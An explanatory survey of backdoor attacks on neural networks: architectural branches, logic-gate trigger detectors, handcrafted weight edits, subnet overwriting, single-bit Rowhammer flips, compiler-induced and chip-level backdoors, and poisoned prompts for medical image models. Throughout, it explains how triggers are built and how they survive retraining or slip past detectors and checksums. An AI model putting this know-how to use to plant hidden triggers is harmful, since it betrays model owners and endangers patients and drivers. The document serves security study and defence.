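DeepPayload's detector uses learned weights to recognise the icon, and would lose them if a user kept the altered graph but wiped all the weights and trained again. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), looked for a branch that survives this retraining. Their attacker changes only the architecture and can use only common operations, while the victim supplies the data and trains the model.

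Such an attacker doesn't know what the weights will be. The detector therefore has to read the picture itself, because after a few layers with unknown weights nobody can say what the trigger will look like. It also has to work without learned numbers. Bober-Irizar and his co-authors chose a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger and detected it with this formula, in which x is the brightness of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white:

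A = avg[(exp(βx) − δ)^α] × avg[(exp(−βx) − δ)^α]

Each average runs over a small block of pixels. The first is large if the block contains white pixels and the second if it contains black ones, so the product is large only if the block contains both. For an earlier version that detected only white pixels, the researchers set β and δ to 1 and α to 10. With those values, a white pixel contributes (e − 1)^10, or about 224, to the first average, a black pixel contributes 0.01 and a mid-grey pixel nothing. A checkerboard of five white and four black pixels then gives A ≈ 125 × 100, or roughly 12,400, while an all-white block gives about 2.3. The checkerboard version is therefore harder to trigger by accident than the earlier one, which any white patch could trigger.

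However, the formula does not depend on where the pixels are within the block. Two white rows above a black one give about 11,200, nearly as much as the checkerboard, so a hard edge between pure white and pure black would also trigger the override. Photographs seldom contain such an edge, but a scanned page of text might.

The altered network adds A to the numbers that pass from the layers that extract features to the layers that choose the label. A is close to zero and has little effect unless the picture contains the trigger, in which case it outweighs everything else. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the tampered network classified 80.2% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for an untampered one. Its accuracy fell to 10.0% on pictures with the checkerboard trigger, which is no better than guessing.

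The researchers then tested whether the branch would survive two kinds of further training. First they took a tampered classifier for German road signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded gradually, and another that an attacker had written directly into the weights disappeared after one pass through the data, but the architectural backdoor remained. Next they took a network trained on CIFAR-10, reset all its weights and trained it to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. As expected, the two backdoors in the weights no longer had any effect. With the architectural backdoor, the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance, and accuracy on clean faces was modestly lower.

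In the example from the face test, the network classified every picture with the checkerboard as the actor Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen him, because the label a swamped network returns depends on the weights of its last layers, which didn't exist when the attacker wrote the branch. The attack is therefore untargeted, meaning that the attacker can cause an error but can't choose which wrong label the model returns. This would be enough to keep a driver off the record at the private road, but it would not let anyone log in as a particular person.

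Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a targeted version, which adds A to the score of only one chosen class. On CIFAR-10, it produced that class every time after retraining from scratch, whichever class they chose. They concentrated on the untargeted version because an ordinary final layer treats all classes alike, so one that treats a single class differently is much easier to notice.

Another weakness is that if the training data accidentally sets off the detector, training can teach the later layers to cancel out its signal. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some of their constructions. Langford and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add that the branch fires only some of the time and relies on operations that ONNX doesn't support.

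### Detectors made of logic gates

A later design removes most of these limits. Langford and colleagues released it as a preprint in February 2024 and published it at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It can detect any pattern of pixels the attacker likes, because it builds the detector from logic gates, the simple yes-or-no operations from which engineers make computer chips. The basic gate is NAND, which returns 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. For inputs of 0 or 1, it takes only addition, subtraction and the sign function, which turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is:

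nand(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

If a and b are both 1, the sum and the result are both 0. Otherwise, the sum is 1 or 2 and the result is 1. Every other logical function can be built from NAND gates. For instance, the attacker can get "and" by subtracting the result of NAND from 1.

Take a checkerboard of two by two pixels, with p1 and p2 in the top row, p3 and p4 in the bottom row, 1 for white and 0 for black. Its detector is

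d = p1 and (not p2) and (not p3) and p4

The gates output 1 for a checkerboard (pixels 1, 0, 0, 1) and 0 for an edge, such as a white row above a black one (1, 1, 0, 0). The exponential formula cannot distinguish the two. A larger trigger needs more gates of the same kind.

These operations have no trainable parameters, and all of them occur in ordinary networks. Langford and colleagues randomly searched combinations of four operations and found 1,067 that compute NAND exactly and 7,709 that come very close, so a platform could not stop the attack by banning one formula.

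An imprecise detector is often good enough. If it returns 1 for the trigger and a lower value for everything else, raising its output to the 20th power leaves 1 unchanged but turns 0.7 into 0.0008. In the researchers' experiments, detectors with an average error of 0.1 on clean inputs lowered the network's accuracy by about two points at worst, and in most cases had no measurable effect.

With such a detector, the attacker can use the same selection formula as DeepPayload, with d in place of m. The two methods differ in how they detect the trigger. DeepPayload's trained detector copes with cameras, distance and bad light, but it sometimes misses the trigger or raises a false alarm. The gates make no mistakes, but only because they compare exact values. Langford and colleagues used a digital checkerboard in all their experiments, although their method allows any pattern. A printed checkerboard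 seen through a lens would have slightly different pixel values each time. The researchers point out that a branch can also read a more abstract description of the picture, such as the output of early layers that the user never retrains, and one of their examples reads the model's own class scores. This might make a physical trigger possible, but they did not measure how well it would work.

### Three choices in designing a branch

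The 12 kinds of branch that Langford and colleagues describe come from three choices the attacker makes. The first is how to detect the trigger. A constant-based detector compares the input with a trigger pattern stored in the graph. An operator-based detector uses operations such as pooling and slicing instead of a stored pattern, which leaves less for an inspector to find.

The second choice is how the signal travels from the detector to the point where it takes effect. It can take a separate path, as in DeepPayload and the checkerboard design. A shared path runs through the same layers as the ordinary data, so the attacker has to alter that data. An interleaved path leaves the ordinary route and rejoins it several times, with a small detector at each stage. Langford and colleagues expect this kind to be the hardest to find, and it is also difficult to build.

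The last choice is between a targeted attack, which produces a particular wrong answer, and an untargeted one.

The researchers built all 12 kinds and trained them on CIFAR-10. Each reached a 100% attack success rate with no loss of clean accuracy. They differed in how much they slowed the model and how much code they needed.

| Path and goal | Slowdown, operator-based | Slowdown, constant-based | Extra lines of code |
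|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, targeted | 11,380% | 4.5% | over 100 |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% | 4.4% | 6–8 |
| Separate, targeted | 6.0% | 4.6% | 7–8 |
| Separate, untargeted | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6–9 |
| Interleaved, targeted | 7.7% | 6.2% | 16–20 |
| Interleaved, untargeted | 8.0% | 6.4% | 15–22 |

The shared, targeted kind needs so much code because the signal passes through layers whose weights the attacker doesn't know. To get a chosen answer from those layers, the attacker must give them something that looks like a genuine member of the target class, which is harder when the classes are more varied. The operator-based version of this kind makes the model more than 100 times slower, which any user would notice. The other kinds need six to 22 extra lines, in a file that may have hundreds or thousands.

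### Why retraining leaves the branch in place

Training changes weights and nothing else, so it cannot change a detector that has none. This alone doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives, because the rest of the network might learn to compensate for it, as it sometimes did with the checkerboard formula. Langford and colleagues show why that doesn't happen when the detector is exact. Their simplest construction sets the output to zero when the trigger is present:

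f*(x) = (1 − d(x))·f(x)

To decide how to adjust a weight w, training calculates how much the output would change if w changed slightly. For this construction, the answer is

∂f*/∂w = (1 − d(x))·∂f/∂w

On a clean input, d is 0 and the result is the same as for the untampered network, so training proceeds as if the branch were not there. On an input with the trigger, d is 1 and the result is 0, so that example does not change the weights, even if the user has labelled it correctly. Training therefore never pushes the network towards ignoring the trigger. The sign function also hinders trigger inversion, because it is flat almost everywhere and leaves the search no gradient to follow.

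The researchers confirmed this by training networks with and without the branch from the same random starting point, with all randomness switched off during training. The final weights were identical to the last bit. For the same reason, an attacker can also add the branch to a network that someone else has already trained. When the researchers trained a clean ResNet-18 to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into tampered versions of the network, the versions with precise detectors scored within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the original.

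The survival figure to quote is thus 100%, measured on CIFAR-10 with a digital checkerboard after training from scratch. Childress and colleagues attribute figures of 96.2% and under 2% to the same researchers, supposedly from retraining on ImageNet. The preprint's tables of attack results cover only CIFAR-10 and contain neither number, so both need tracing to a source before anyone relies on them. Even without those two figures, the conclusion that the branch survives and the poisoned weights don't still holds, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues measured it with a different design.

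Two different papers describe attacks called TrojanNet, but the survey by Childress and colleagues cites a single paper for both, so its account needs similar care. In one attack, the attacker attaches a small, separately trained network that recognises a tiny pattern of pixels, much as in DeepPayload. In the other, the attacker hides a whole second model in the weights of the first and recovers it by putting those weights in a secret order.

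Because the branch has no weights, a user who knows about it can easily remove it by loading the trained weights into a clean definition of the same network, without losing anything. Noticing the branch is harder, and most of the reviewers in Langford and colleagues' small study missed it.

### HiddenLayer's comparison

HiddenLayer calls its version of the injected branch ShadowLogic. In a test for the company, Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared it with a trained backdoor on the same small network, which decides whether a security camera's picture contains a person. The trigger, a red square in the top left corner, was meant to make the network answer "no person". They had ChatGPT write the branch, which still worked after they converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT, a format for running models on Nvidia's chips.

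For the trained backdoor, they fine-tuned the original network on pictures in which 30% of the people had the red square and the label "no person". They then fine-tuned both tampered models briefly on clean data, as a customer might.

| Model | Clean accuracy | "No person" when the red square is present |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Injected branch | 76.8% | 100% |
| Injected branch after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
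| Trained backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Trained backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The unaltered model has no backdoor but gave the attacker's answer for 36.2% of the pictures with a red square, because it is not very accurate. The trained backdoor raised that rate by 37.6 percentage points. Ring and Divyanshu write that the backdoor "more than halved in efficacy" after fine-tuning and that longer training would weaken it further, but by their own figures, fine-tuning had already removed the whole increase.

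The trained backdoor used for comparison was weak. It lowered the model's clean accuracy by more than nine points, about three times the largest drop from Gu and colleagues' road-sign backdoors. A more carefully trained backdoor might have survived such short fine-tuning. The test also covers only one small network and one trigger, and HiddenLayer sells a scanner that, according to the same article, detects these branches. The result for the branch is still believable because it follows from how the branch is built.

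The perfect score depends on how the trigger reaches the model. ChatGPT's code checks that four pixels in the corner are pure red, allowing only a tiny rounding error. Someone walking past the camera with a red card would be very unlikely to produce that, so an intruder would have to edit the image.

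## Can the tampering hide in the weights, the compiler or the chip?

An owner who notices an injected branch can easily remove it, but attackers can also plant a backdoor without adding a branch. They can edit the existing weights, flip a bit in the memory of the machine running the model, add the trigger check during compilation, or build part of the backdoor into the chip. The graph the owner reviews then contains no extra operations.

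### A neuron that waits for the trigger

In most image networks, a neuron returns the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias, if the result is positive, and 0 otherwise. One neuron is enough to detect a simple trigger. Take the two-by-two checkerboard from the logic-gate detector, in which p1 and p4 are white (1) and p2 and p3 are black (0):

a = max(0, 20·(p1 − p2 − p3 + p4) − 20)

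The checkerboard gives a = 20·2 − 20 = 20. Any other arrangement of black and white pixels gives 0, because the bracket is then at most 1. The attacker connects this neuron to the score for "dog" with a weight of 1. Suppose a clean picture of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The neuron adds nothing, so the model outputs "cat". With the checkerboard in the corner, the score for "dog" rises to 23 and the model outputs "dog".

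Unlike exact gates, the neuron tolerates some blurring. If a camera turns the white pixels into 0.9 and the black ones into 0.1, a is still 12 and "dog" wins 15 to 8. But the neuron doesn't erase the original scores as an injected branch does, so a picture that scored 30 for "cat" would keep its correct label.

Fine-tuning on clean pictures doesn't affect this neuron, because its output on them is 0. Training changes each outgoing weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it, so those weights stay the same. The incoming weights don't change either, because a small change to them would leave the output at 0. Training from scratch does destroy the neuron, since it exists only as weights.

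### Handcrafted backdoors

An attacker who can't add neurons has to take over some that the model can do without. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) shows how to turn such neurons into a path from the trigger to the target class. The attacker is in the same position as the dishonest firm in BadNets, but edits a finished model instead of training one on false labels. The attacker needs 50 to 250 ordinary images and doesn't need access to the training data.

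To find the neurons that matter least, the attacker sets each one to zero in turn and measures accuracy on about 100 images. The attacker then runs the same images with and without the trigger to see which of those neurons respond to it most, and selects between 3% and 10% of the neurons in each layer. At first, the selected neurons' responses to clean and triggered images overlap, so the attacker increases the weights leading into them until the overlap is below 1%. Finally, the attacker strengthens the connections from these neurons to the target class's score.

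Convolutional layers slide small patterns called filters across the picture, and each filter responds most strongly to a patch that looks like itself. The attacker can therefore replace one to three of the first layer's filters with copies of the trigger. For deeper networks, Hong and his co-authors also adjust the trigger to suit the network.

Two precautions make the edits harder to remove or notice. A "guard bias" lowers the chosen neurons' output on clean pictures to about zero, as the −20 does in the toy neuron. The attacker also keeps the new filter weights below the largest weight already in the layer.

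Hong and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces of public figures. The attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about three percentage points. The editing took a few minutes on small networks and an hour on the largest.

They then fine-tuned the models for five passes over clean data. The handcrafted backdoors still succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for backdoors made by poisoning. The advantage is small, and with one trigger on CIFAR-10 the poisoned backdoor did better, by 96% to 92%. The result also supports the suspicion that Ring and Divyanshu's trained backdoor was weak.

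However, whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning may depend on the new data. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of pictures the model was first trained on. In the test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, a backdoor written directly into the weights quickly disappeared when the model was fine-tuned on another country's road signs. Hong and colleagues accept that long enough fine-tuning always removes the backdoor, because it amounts to training a new model.

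Pruning, which removes the filters that respond least to clean pictures, left the backdoors with a success rate of at least 81%. On CIFAR-10, it weakened the handcrafted backdoors (81–90% success after pruning) more than the poisoned ones (93–98%).

The researchers also tried Neural Cleanse, the best-known form of trigger inversion. Trigger inversion searches for the smallest change that pushes all inputs into one class. On handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse flagged the handcrafted models at most 10% of the time if the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, which is at least 18% of the picture. With a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels, evading the test reduced the attack's success by 46%. So an attacker could escape this test only by making the trigger conspicuous or the attack less reliable.

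Hong and colleagues argue that no automatic tool will find every backdoor of this kind, because neurons can act as logic gates and a network can hide a malicious function just as a compiled program can. Microsoft demonstrated a backdoor of the same kind, planted by editing a handful of weights.

### Overwriting a strip of the network

Handcrafting requires the attacker to read the weights and run the model many times, which malware on someone else's phone can't easily do. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an edit that the attacker prepares entirely in advance, using the tiny malicious network that Childress and colleagues cite. The attacker has to know the victim model's architecture but not its weights.

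The attacker trains a very narrow network on their own computer, often a single channel wide, that returns about 0 for clean pictures and about 20 for pictures with the trigger. A script on the victim's machine then copies this network's weights over a strip of the same shape in the model. It sets the connections between the strip and the rest of the model to 0, so that neither affects the other, and connects the end of the strip to the target class's score. The strip does the same job as the toy neuron, but its many layers let it recognise a physical object.

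The script can overwrite any strip, and the same script works on every model with that architecture, whoever trained it. Qi and colleagues therefore warn that a computer virus could plant backdoors as it spreads. They showed in the laboratory that existing attack tools could deliver the script.

Overwriting one channel of a VGG-16 network gave a reported 100% success rate on CIFAR-10, with a loss of 0.02% in clean accuracy. The loss is so small because most layers of VGG-16 have hundreds of channels. On ImageNet, the success rate was over 99% and the loss was under 1%. *ImpNet* (2022), a paper on backdoors added during compilation, lists the method's success rate as 96.1% in a comparison, so the 100% may be a favourable case.

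### One flipped bit

A script that overwrites weights needs permission to write to the model, but an attack called Rowhammer can change memory that the attacker's program isn't allowed to write to. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charge in the rows beside it until some of their bits flip.

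Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, claimed the first complete backdoor planted this way on real hardware. Their method and several others needed more than one bit flip, which is a serious obstacle because only a few scattered cells in a chip will flip, and each has to line up with a bit the attacker wants to change. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flips to one with an attack called OneFlip.

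A single bit can have a large effect because of how computers store weights. The standard 32-bit format has one bit for the sign s, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m:

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

The weight 0.75 has e = 126 (01111110 in binary) and m = 0.5, which gives 2^−1 × 1.5. Flipping the last bit of e makes it 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. In general, changing an exponent bit worth n from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^n.

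| Weight before | Exponent bits | Value of flipped bit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 01111110 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.09375 | 01111011 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.00586 | 01110111 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 01111110 | 128 | 2.55 × 10^38 |

The flip in the last row would ruin the model. OneFlip therefore leaves the top exponent bit unchanged and looks for positive weights in which exactly one of the other seven exponent bits is 0. Flipping that bit always gives a number between 1 and 2, whereas most weights lie between −1 and 1.

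The attacker chooses a weight in the last layer that connects some neuron N to the target class, then searches for a faint pattern that makes N respond strongly. In the researchers' example, N outputs 0.1 for a clean picture and 10 for one with the pattern. Flipping one bit of the weight changes it from 0.75 to 1.5, which raises N's contribution to the target class from 0.075 to 0.15 on the clean picture and from 7.5 to 15 on the triggered one. A weight of 1.5 is still too small to decide the label without the trigger.

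In OneFlip, the attacker chooses which weight to change and then computes a trigger to suit it, whereas BadNets starts with the trigger and finds weights to match. A OneFlip attacker therefore can't decide in advance to use a yellow sticker. The trigger is like an adversarial example in this respect, and in the tests it was a digital pattern blended into the image file.

| Pictures and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost, points | Attack success rate |
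|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| German road signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

On average, the attack succeeds 99.6% of the time and lowers accuracy by 0.06 points. These averages describe the best candidates, because the attack keeps a weight only if flipping it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1% and the trigger works on all 1,024 of the attacker's sample pictures.

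Flipping even a single bit has strict requirements. Li, Meng and colleagues assume that the attacker can read all the model's weights and run a program on the same machine. They tested two machines with desktop processors, one with Samsung DDR3 memory and one with Hynix DDR4. Their scan found 22,918 cells that would flip, of which 11,660 flipped from 0 to 1, the direction OneFlip needs. The attacker then has to move the part of the model containing the chosen weight so that the target bit sits in one of these cells. The cells stayed vulnerable after a restart. Error-correcting memory, which most consumer machines lack, makes the attack harder.

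*ROBBIN* (2026) argues that OneFlip and its predecessors ignore the other bits that flip at the same time. Each memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells, and hammering a row may flip several of them. A stray flip in the top exponent bit of another weight would ruin the model. A backdoor that works on one device may therefore fail on another. The success rates above assume that the intended bit flips and no others do.

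*Tossing in the Dark* drops the assumption that the attacker shares the whole model in memory, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* claims a similar result for quantised models, which store their weights as small whole numbers.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

A compiler turns the graph into instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* describes an attack that adds the trigger check at this stage, so the training data, the weights and the graph can all be clean. It reports a 100% success rate for both image and text models, with no loss of accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

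The researchers examined one infected text model with Ghidra, a tool for taking compiled programs apart. The top-level chart of the program's possible paths was identical to that of a clean build. The difference was in one subfunction of 12,000 lines, which had gained about 600. An inspector could find those lines by comparing the program with a clean build. Without a clean build, the researchers consider detection intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the exact attack.

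*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker prepares the model but does not tamper with the compiler. The model ignores the trigger until it is compiled. After that, the attack success rate is 100%, and clean inputs get the same answers as before. The researchers tested six models with three compilers and two hardware configurations.

This is possible because compiled and uncompiled models don't do exactly the same arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Above 16,777,216, the 32-bit format can hold only every second whole number. Adding 1 to that number and then 1 again leaves it unchanged, because the computer rounds away each 1 in turn. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Now let p1 and p4 be two trigger pixels, again with values of 0 or 1, and let a neuron compute

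a = max(0, 10·((16,777,216 + p1 + p4) − 16,777,216))

If the computer adds from left to right, this neuron returns 0 for every picture. If a compiler reorders the sum to add p1 and p4 first, the neuron returns 20 when both pixels are white. That would be enough to change "cat" to "dog" in the earlier example.

This toy example only illustrates the principle. Its constant of nearly 17 million would stand out in a list of weights, but the paper reports that minimal numerical differences are enough. The researchers also examined 100 real-world models and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them, which suggests that compilation can change a model's answers even if nobody intended it.

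A trusted compiler stops *ImpNet* but doesn't protect against a model prepared for that compiler. Even thorough testing before compilation misses both attacks, because neither backdoor works until the model is compiled. An owner has to test the compiled program. Comparing its answers with the original model's on ordinary pictures won't help, because they differ only when the trigger is present.

### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

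*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) considers phones, cars and other devices that run a model on a custom chip. The company that sells the device often has another firm design or manufacture the chip. If dishonest, that firm can alter both the chip and the model it receives for installation. The attack doesn't apply to ordinary processors or the GPUs in data centres.

The simplest version resembles the toy neuron without its strong connection to "dog". One neuron in the first layer responds to a 3-by-3-pixel trigger, but its output affects later layers too little to change the label, so the model classifies triggered pictures correctly on any normal computer. On the tampered chip, a small circuit monitors only the sign bit of this neuron's output. When the output becomes positive, a second circuit adds a large amount to the target class's score.

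Because an inspector might check the first layer's neurons one by one, the researchers built another version that uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. The circuit compares the exponent of each neuron's output with a threshold and acts only if all three are high enough. A high exponent means a large number, so the circuit doesn't need to do any arithmetic. The researchers needed 100 pictures to choose the neurons and set their weights.

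| Result across four image collections | One neuron | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate with the tampered chip | 100% | 93.0–100% |
| Attack success rate with the software alone | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0–0.6% |
| Clean accuracy lost, points | 0.1–2.6 | 0.0–2.8 |
| Success with the chip after fine-tuning or pruning | 100% | 89.5–100% |
| Extra chip area | up to 0.08% | up to 0.10% |
| Extra power | up to 1.14% | up to 3.39% |

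Fine-tuning achieved little even when the researchers gave the defender triggered pictures with correct labels. The software already classified those pictures correctly, so training had no errors to fix.

The researchers got the hardware figures by running a circuit design through commercial chip-design tools, and they don't report manufacturing a chip. They argue that normal differences between chips would hide such small circuits, but they didn't test this on hardware. The extra power also matters more for the smallest design, a VGG-16 accelerator that draws only 0.70 milliwatts.

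The results against software defences also need careful reading. Neural Cleanse and another detector, MNTD, missed HAMLOCK in every trial, but they also missed every model with DFBA, a conventional backdoor used for comparison. Two other methods, IBD-PSC and TED, look inside the model as it processes each picture. They caught between 81% and 100% of DFBA's triggered pictures but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. In one HAMLOCK case, IBD-PSC flagged 26.6% of triggered pictures and 27.5% of clean ones.

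All four of these tests examined the software without the chip, so they had no misclassification to find. Amgain and colleagues tried two tests of the finished device, STRIP and BBCaL, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. Both performed close to chance on HAMLOCK and little better on DFBA. This shows that the two methods are weak against such triggers, but not whether a better test could find HAMLOCK on a working device.

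Circuits can also make the trigger more complicated. In a preliminary test with two different squares, the chip changed the output 100% of the time when both were present and 0% of the time when only one was. The researchers also describe a counter that would keep the backdoor inactive until a car had driven a certain distance, so even a tester who knew the trigger would see nothing wrong with a new car. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia recommends checking the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

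### Which copy the owner checks

An owner can compare files, memory, compiled programs or chips, and each attack leaves its traces in different places.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where the change is | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted weights | The finished model and a few images | The delivered weights | Training from scratch |
| Subnet replacement | The architecture and permission to write | The file or memory on the device | Restoring the original file |
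| OneFlip | The weights, a program on the machine and vulnerable memory | One bit in memory | Reloading the model |
| *ImpNet* | Control of the compilation | The compiled program | Recompiling with a trusted compiler |
| Model prepared for a compiler | Control of the model before compilation | The weights, though the backdoor works only once compiled | Replacing the model |
| HAMLOCK | The weights and control of the chip's design or manufacture | Up to three neurons and the chip | Using a different chip |

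The usual way to compare files is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A checksum from the original publisher would expose subnet replacement on disk. But if a dishonest publisher handcrafted the backdoor and calculated the checksum afterwards, the checksum would match. With OneFlip, the file on disk never changes, so the owner would have to check the copy in memory while the model was running. Reloading the model restores the correct bit, but an attacker who still has a program on the machine can flip it again. Li, Meng and colleagues also note that a flip in the last stage of training would become part of the saved model, and every later copy would carry the backdoor with a matching checksum.

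## What makes a hidden misclassification dangerous, and how exposed are medicine and driving?

An owner who can't check every file, compiler and chip needs to know where an undetected backdoor would do the most damage. That depends partly on the attack success rate. It also depends on whether anyone can get the trigger into an input, since the backdoor does no harm otherwise, and on what the model controls. A backdoor that acts on a car's brakes could kill people even if it works only half the time.

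### A rough formula for the damage

A simple product brings the main factors together:

expected loss = D × T × r × s × (1 − c) × L

D is the number of devices that share the tampered model, and T is the number of days until someone notices. r is the average number of triggered inputs a device receives per day, and s is the attack success rate. c is the chance that a person or another system corrects the wrong answer before anyone acts on it, and L is the loss from one uncorrected wrong decision.

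The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Factor | Hospital scan that a radiologist also reads | Car that brakes automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, D | 10 | 1,000 |
| Days until noticed, T | 500 | 5 |
| Triggered inputs per device per day, r | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Triggered inputs in total | 100 | 100 |
| Attack success rate, s | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of correction, c | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions that go through | 19 | 76 |

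Both backdoors produce 95 wrong answers, but four times as many take effect in the cars, because a driver may have only a second to disagree with the model, while a radiologist has minutes. The hospital's backdoor takes 100 times as long to reach the same number of inputs, but it may well go undetected for that long. A crash brings investigators within days, whereas a missed tumour may come to light months later and look like an ordinary mistake. The loss L could be a death in either case.

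Improving review so that c rises from 80% to 90% halves the hospital's loss, while a rise from 20% to 30% reduces the carmaker's by only an eighth.

The formula treats the factors as independent averages, which an attacker can exploit. Someone who chooses which scans to alter will pick those where the false label looks plausible, so c will be lower for these errors than for the model's ordinary ones. An average also hides the possibility that an attacker triggers many copies at once. D matters only if the trigger reaches the devices. For example, a sticker at one crossroads affects only the cars that pass it, however many others run the same model.

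### Backdoors in models that read medical images

The broadest recent test in medicine, *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), attacked four medical foundation models, which are large models trained on medical pictures and the text that accompanies them. Such a model turns a picture and a short description of each class into lists of numbers, then returns the class whose list is closest to the picture's.

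Hospitals have few labelled pictures, so they may adapt such a model by prompt learning. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and tunes only the prompt, a small set of numbers placed in front of each class name. The attacker tunes the prompt and a faint noise pattern together until the model assigns any picture with the pattern to the target class. A checksum of the weights would still match, because the attack doesn't change them.

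The researchers used 32 training pictures per class and poisoned 5% of them, or about three pictures in a task with two classes. The noise changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little to see. But the trigger also includes a 24 by 24 pixel patch in the bottom left corner, which a person could notice.

| Model | Pictures | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, tampered prompt | Attack success rate |
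|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID-19 chest X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP | Pneumonia chest X-rays (RSNA18) | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP | Hospital chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID-19 chest X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP | Pneumonia chest X-rays (RSNA18) | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| BioMedCLIP | Hospital chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |
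| PLIP | Bowel cancer tissue (Kather) | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| PLIP | Cell nuclei from many cancers (PanNuke) | 81.1% | 83.4% | 96.4% |
| PLIP | Digestive tumours (DigestPath) | 92.0% | 90.2% | 96.8% |
| QuiltNet | Bowel cancer tissue (Kather) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| QuiltNet | Cell nuclei from many cancers (PanNuke) | 82.9% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| QuiltNet | Digestive tumours (DigestPath) | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

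In 11 of the 12 cases, clean accuracy fell by no more than three points, and in some it rose. These small differences mean little, because the figures for the clean prompt come from an earlier paper and those for the tampered prompt from a new run. In the twelfth case, MedCLIP on MIMIC, accuracy fell by more than 11 points, which would give a hospital that knew what accuracy to expect a reason to investigate.

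Some of these models are also too weak to do much harm. Even without a backdoor, BioMedCLIP classifies only one hospital X-ray in three correctly, and nobody would base treatment on it. The tissue classifiers, at around 90% accuracy, are closer to what a laboratory might use, but the attack was least reliable on them.

Two other studies had similar results. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training data for a pneumonia X-ray classifier gave an attack success rate of 98.9%, and poisoning 10% gave 100%. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes an attack on PIP-Net, a classifier that explains its answers by showing which parts of the picture led to them. Placing one of four triggers in a randomly chosen corner changed the answer for about 85% of skin lesion pictures and bone X-rays. That figure counts any change of label,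 so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

The number of devices at risk depends partly on whether a backdoor works in more than one model. Khan and colleagues copied tampered prompts and their triggers from one model to another without retuning them. The success rate of backdoors made for MedCLIP fell by less than 10 percentage points on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, how well the backdoor transferred depended on the images. On DigestPath it kept nearly all its strength, but accuracy on images without the trigger fell so much that a user would probably have rejected the prompt.

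### Who could put a trigger into a scan

Khan and colleagues describe two ways to plant the backdoor. A dishonest firm could offer to tune a prompt on a hospital's clean data, or someone could publish a ready-made prompt on a site such as Hugging Face. In both cases, the attacker would still have to get the trigger into a patient's scan, which is harder.

All these medical experiments added the trigger to a digital image file. To do this to an X-ray, an attacker would need control of the scanner's software, the image archive or a program that handles the images on their way to the model. The image also has to reach the model more or less intact. When Khan and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to images with the trigger, the attack's success rate fell to between 45% and 88%, so a system that compresses images could weaken the trigger unintentionally.

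An intruder with that much access could do worse without a backdoor by swapping two patients' scans or painting out a tumour, which might also deceive the radiologist. A backdoor needs no medical skill, and one prepared pattern works on any picture, but it deceives only the model. It is therefore most useful where the model's answer matters more than the picture, as in a program that decides which scans a doctor reads first or approves insurance claims.

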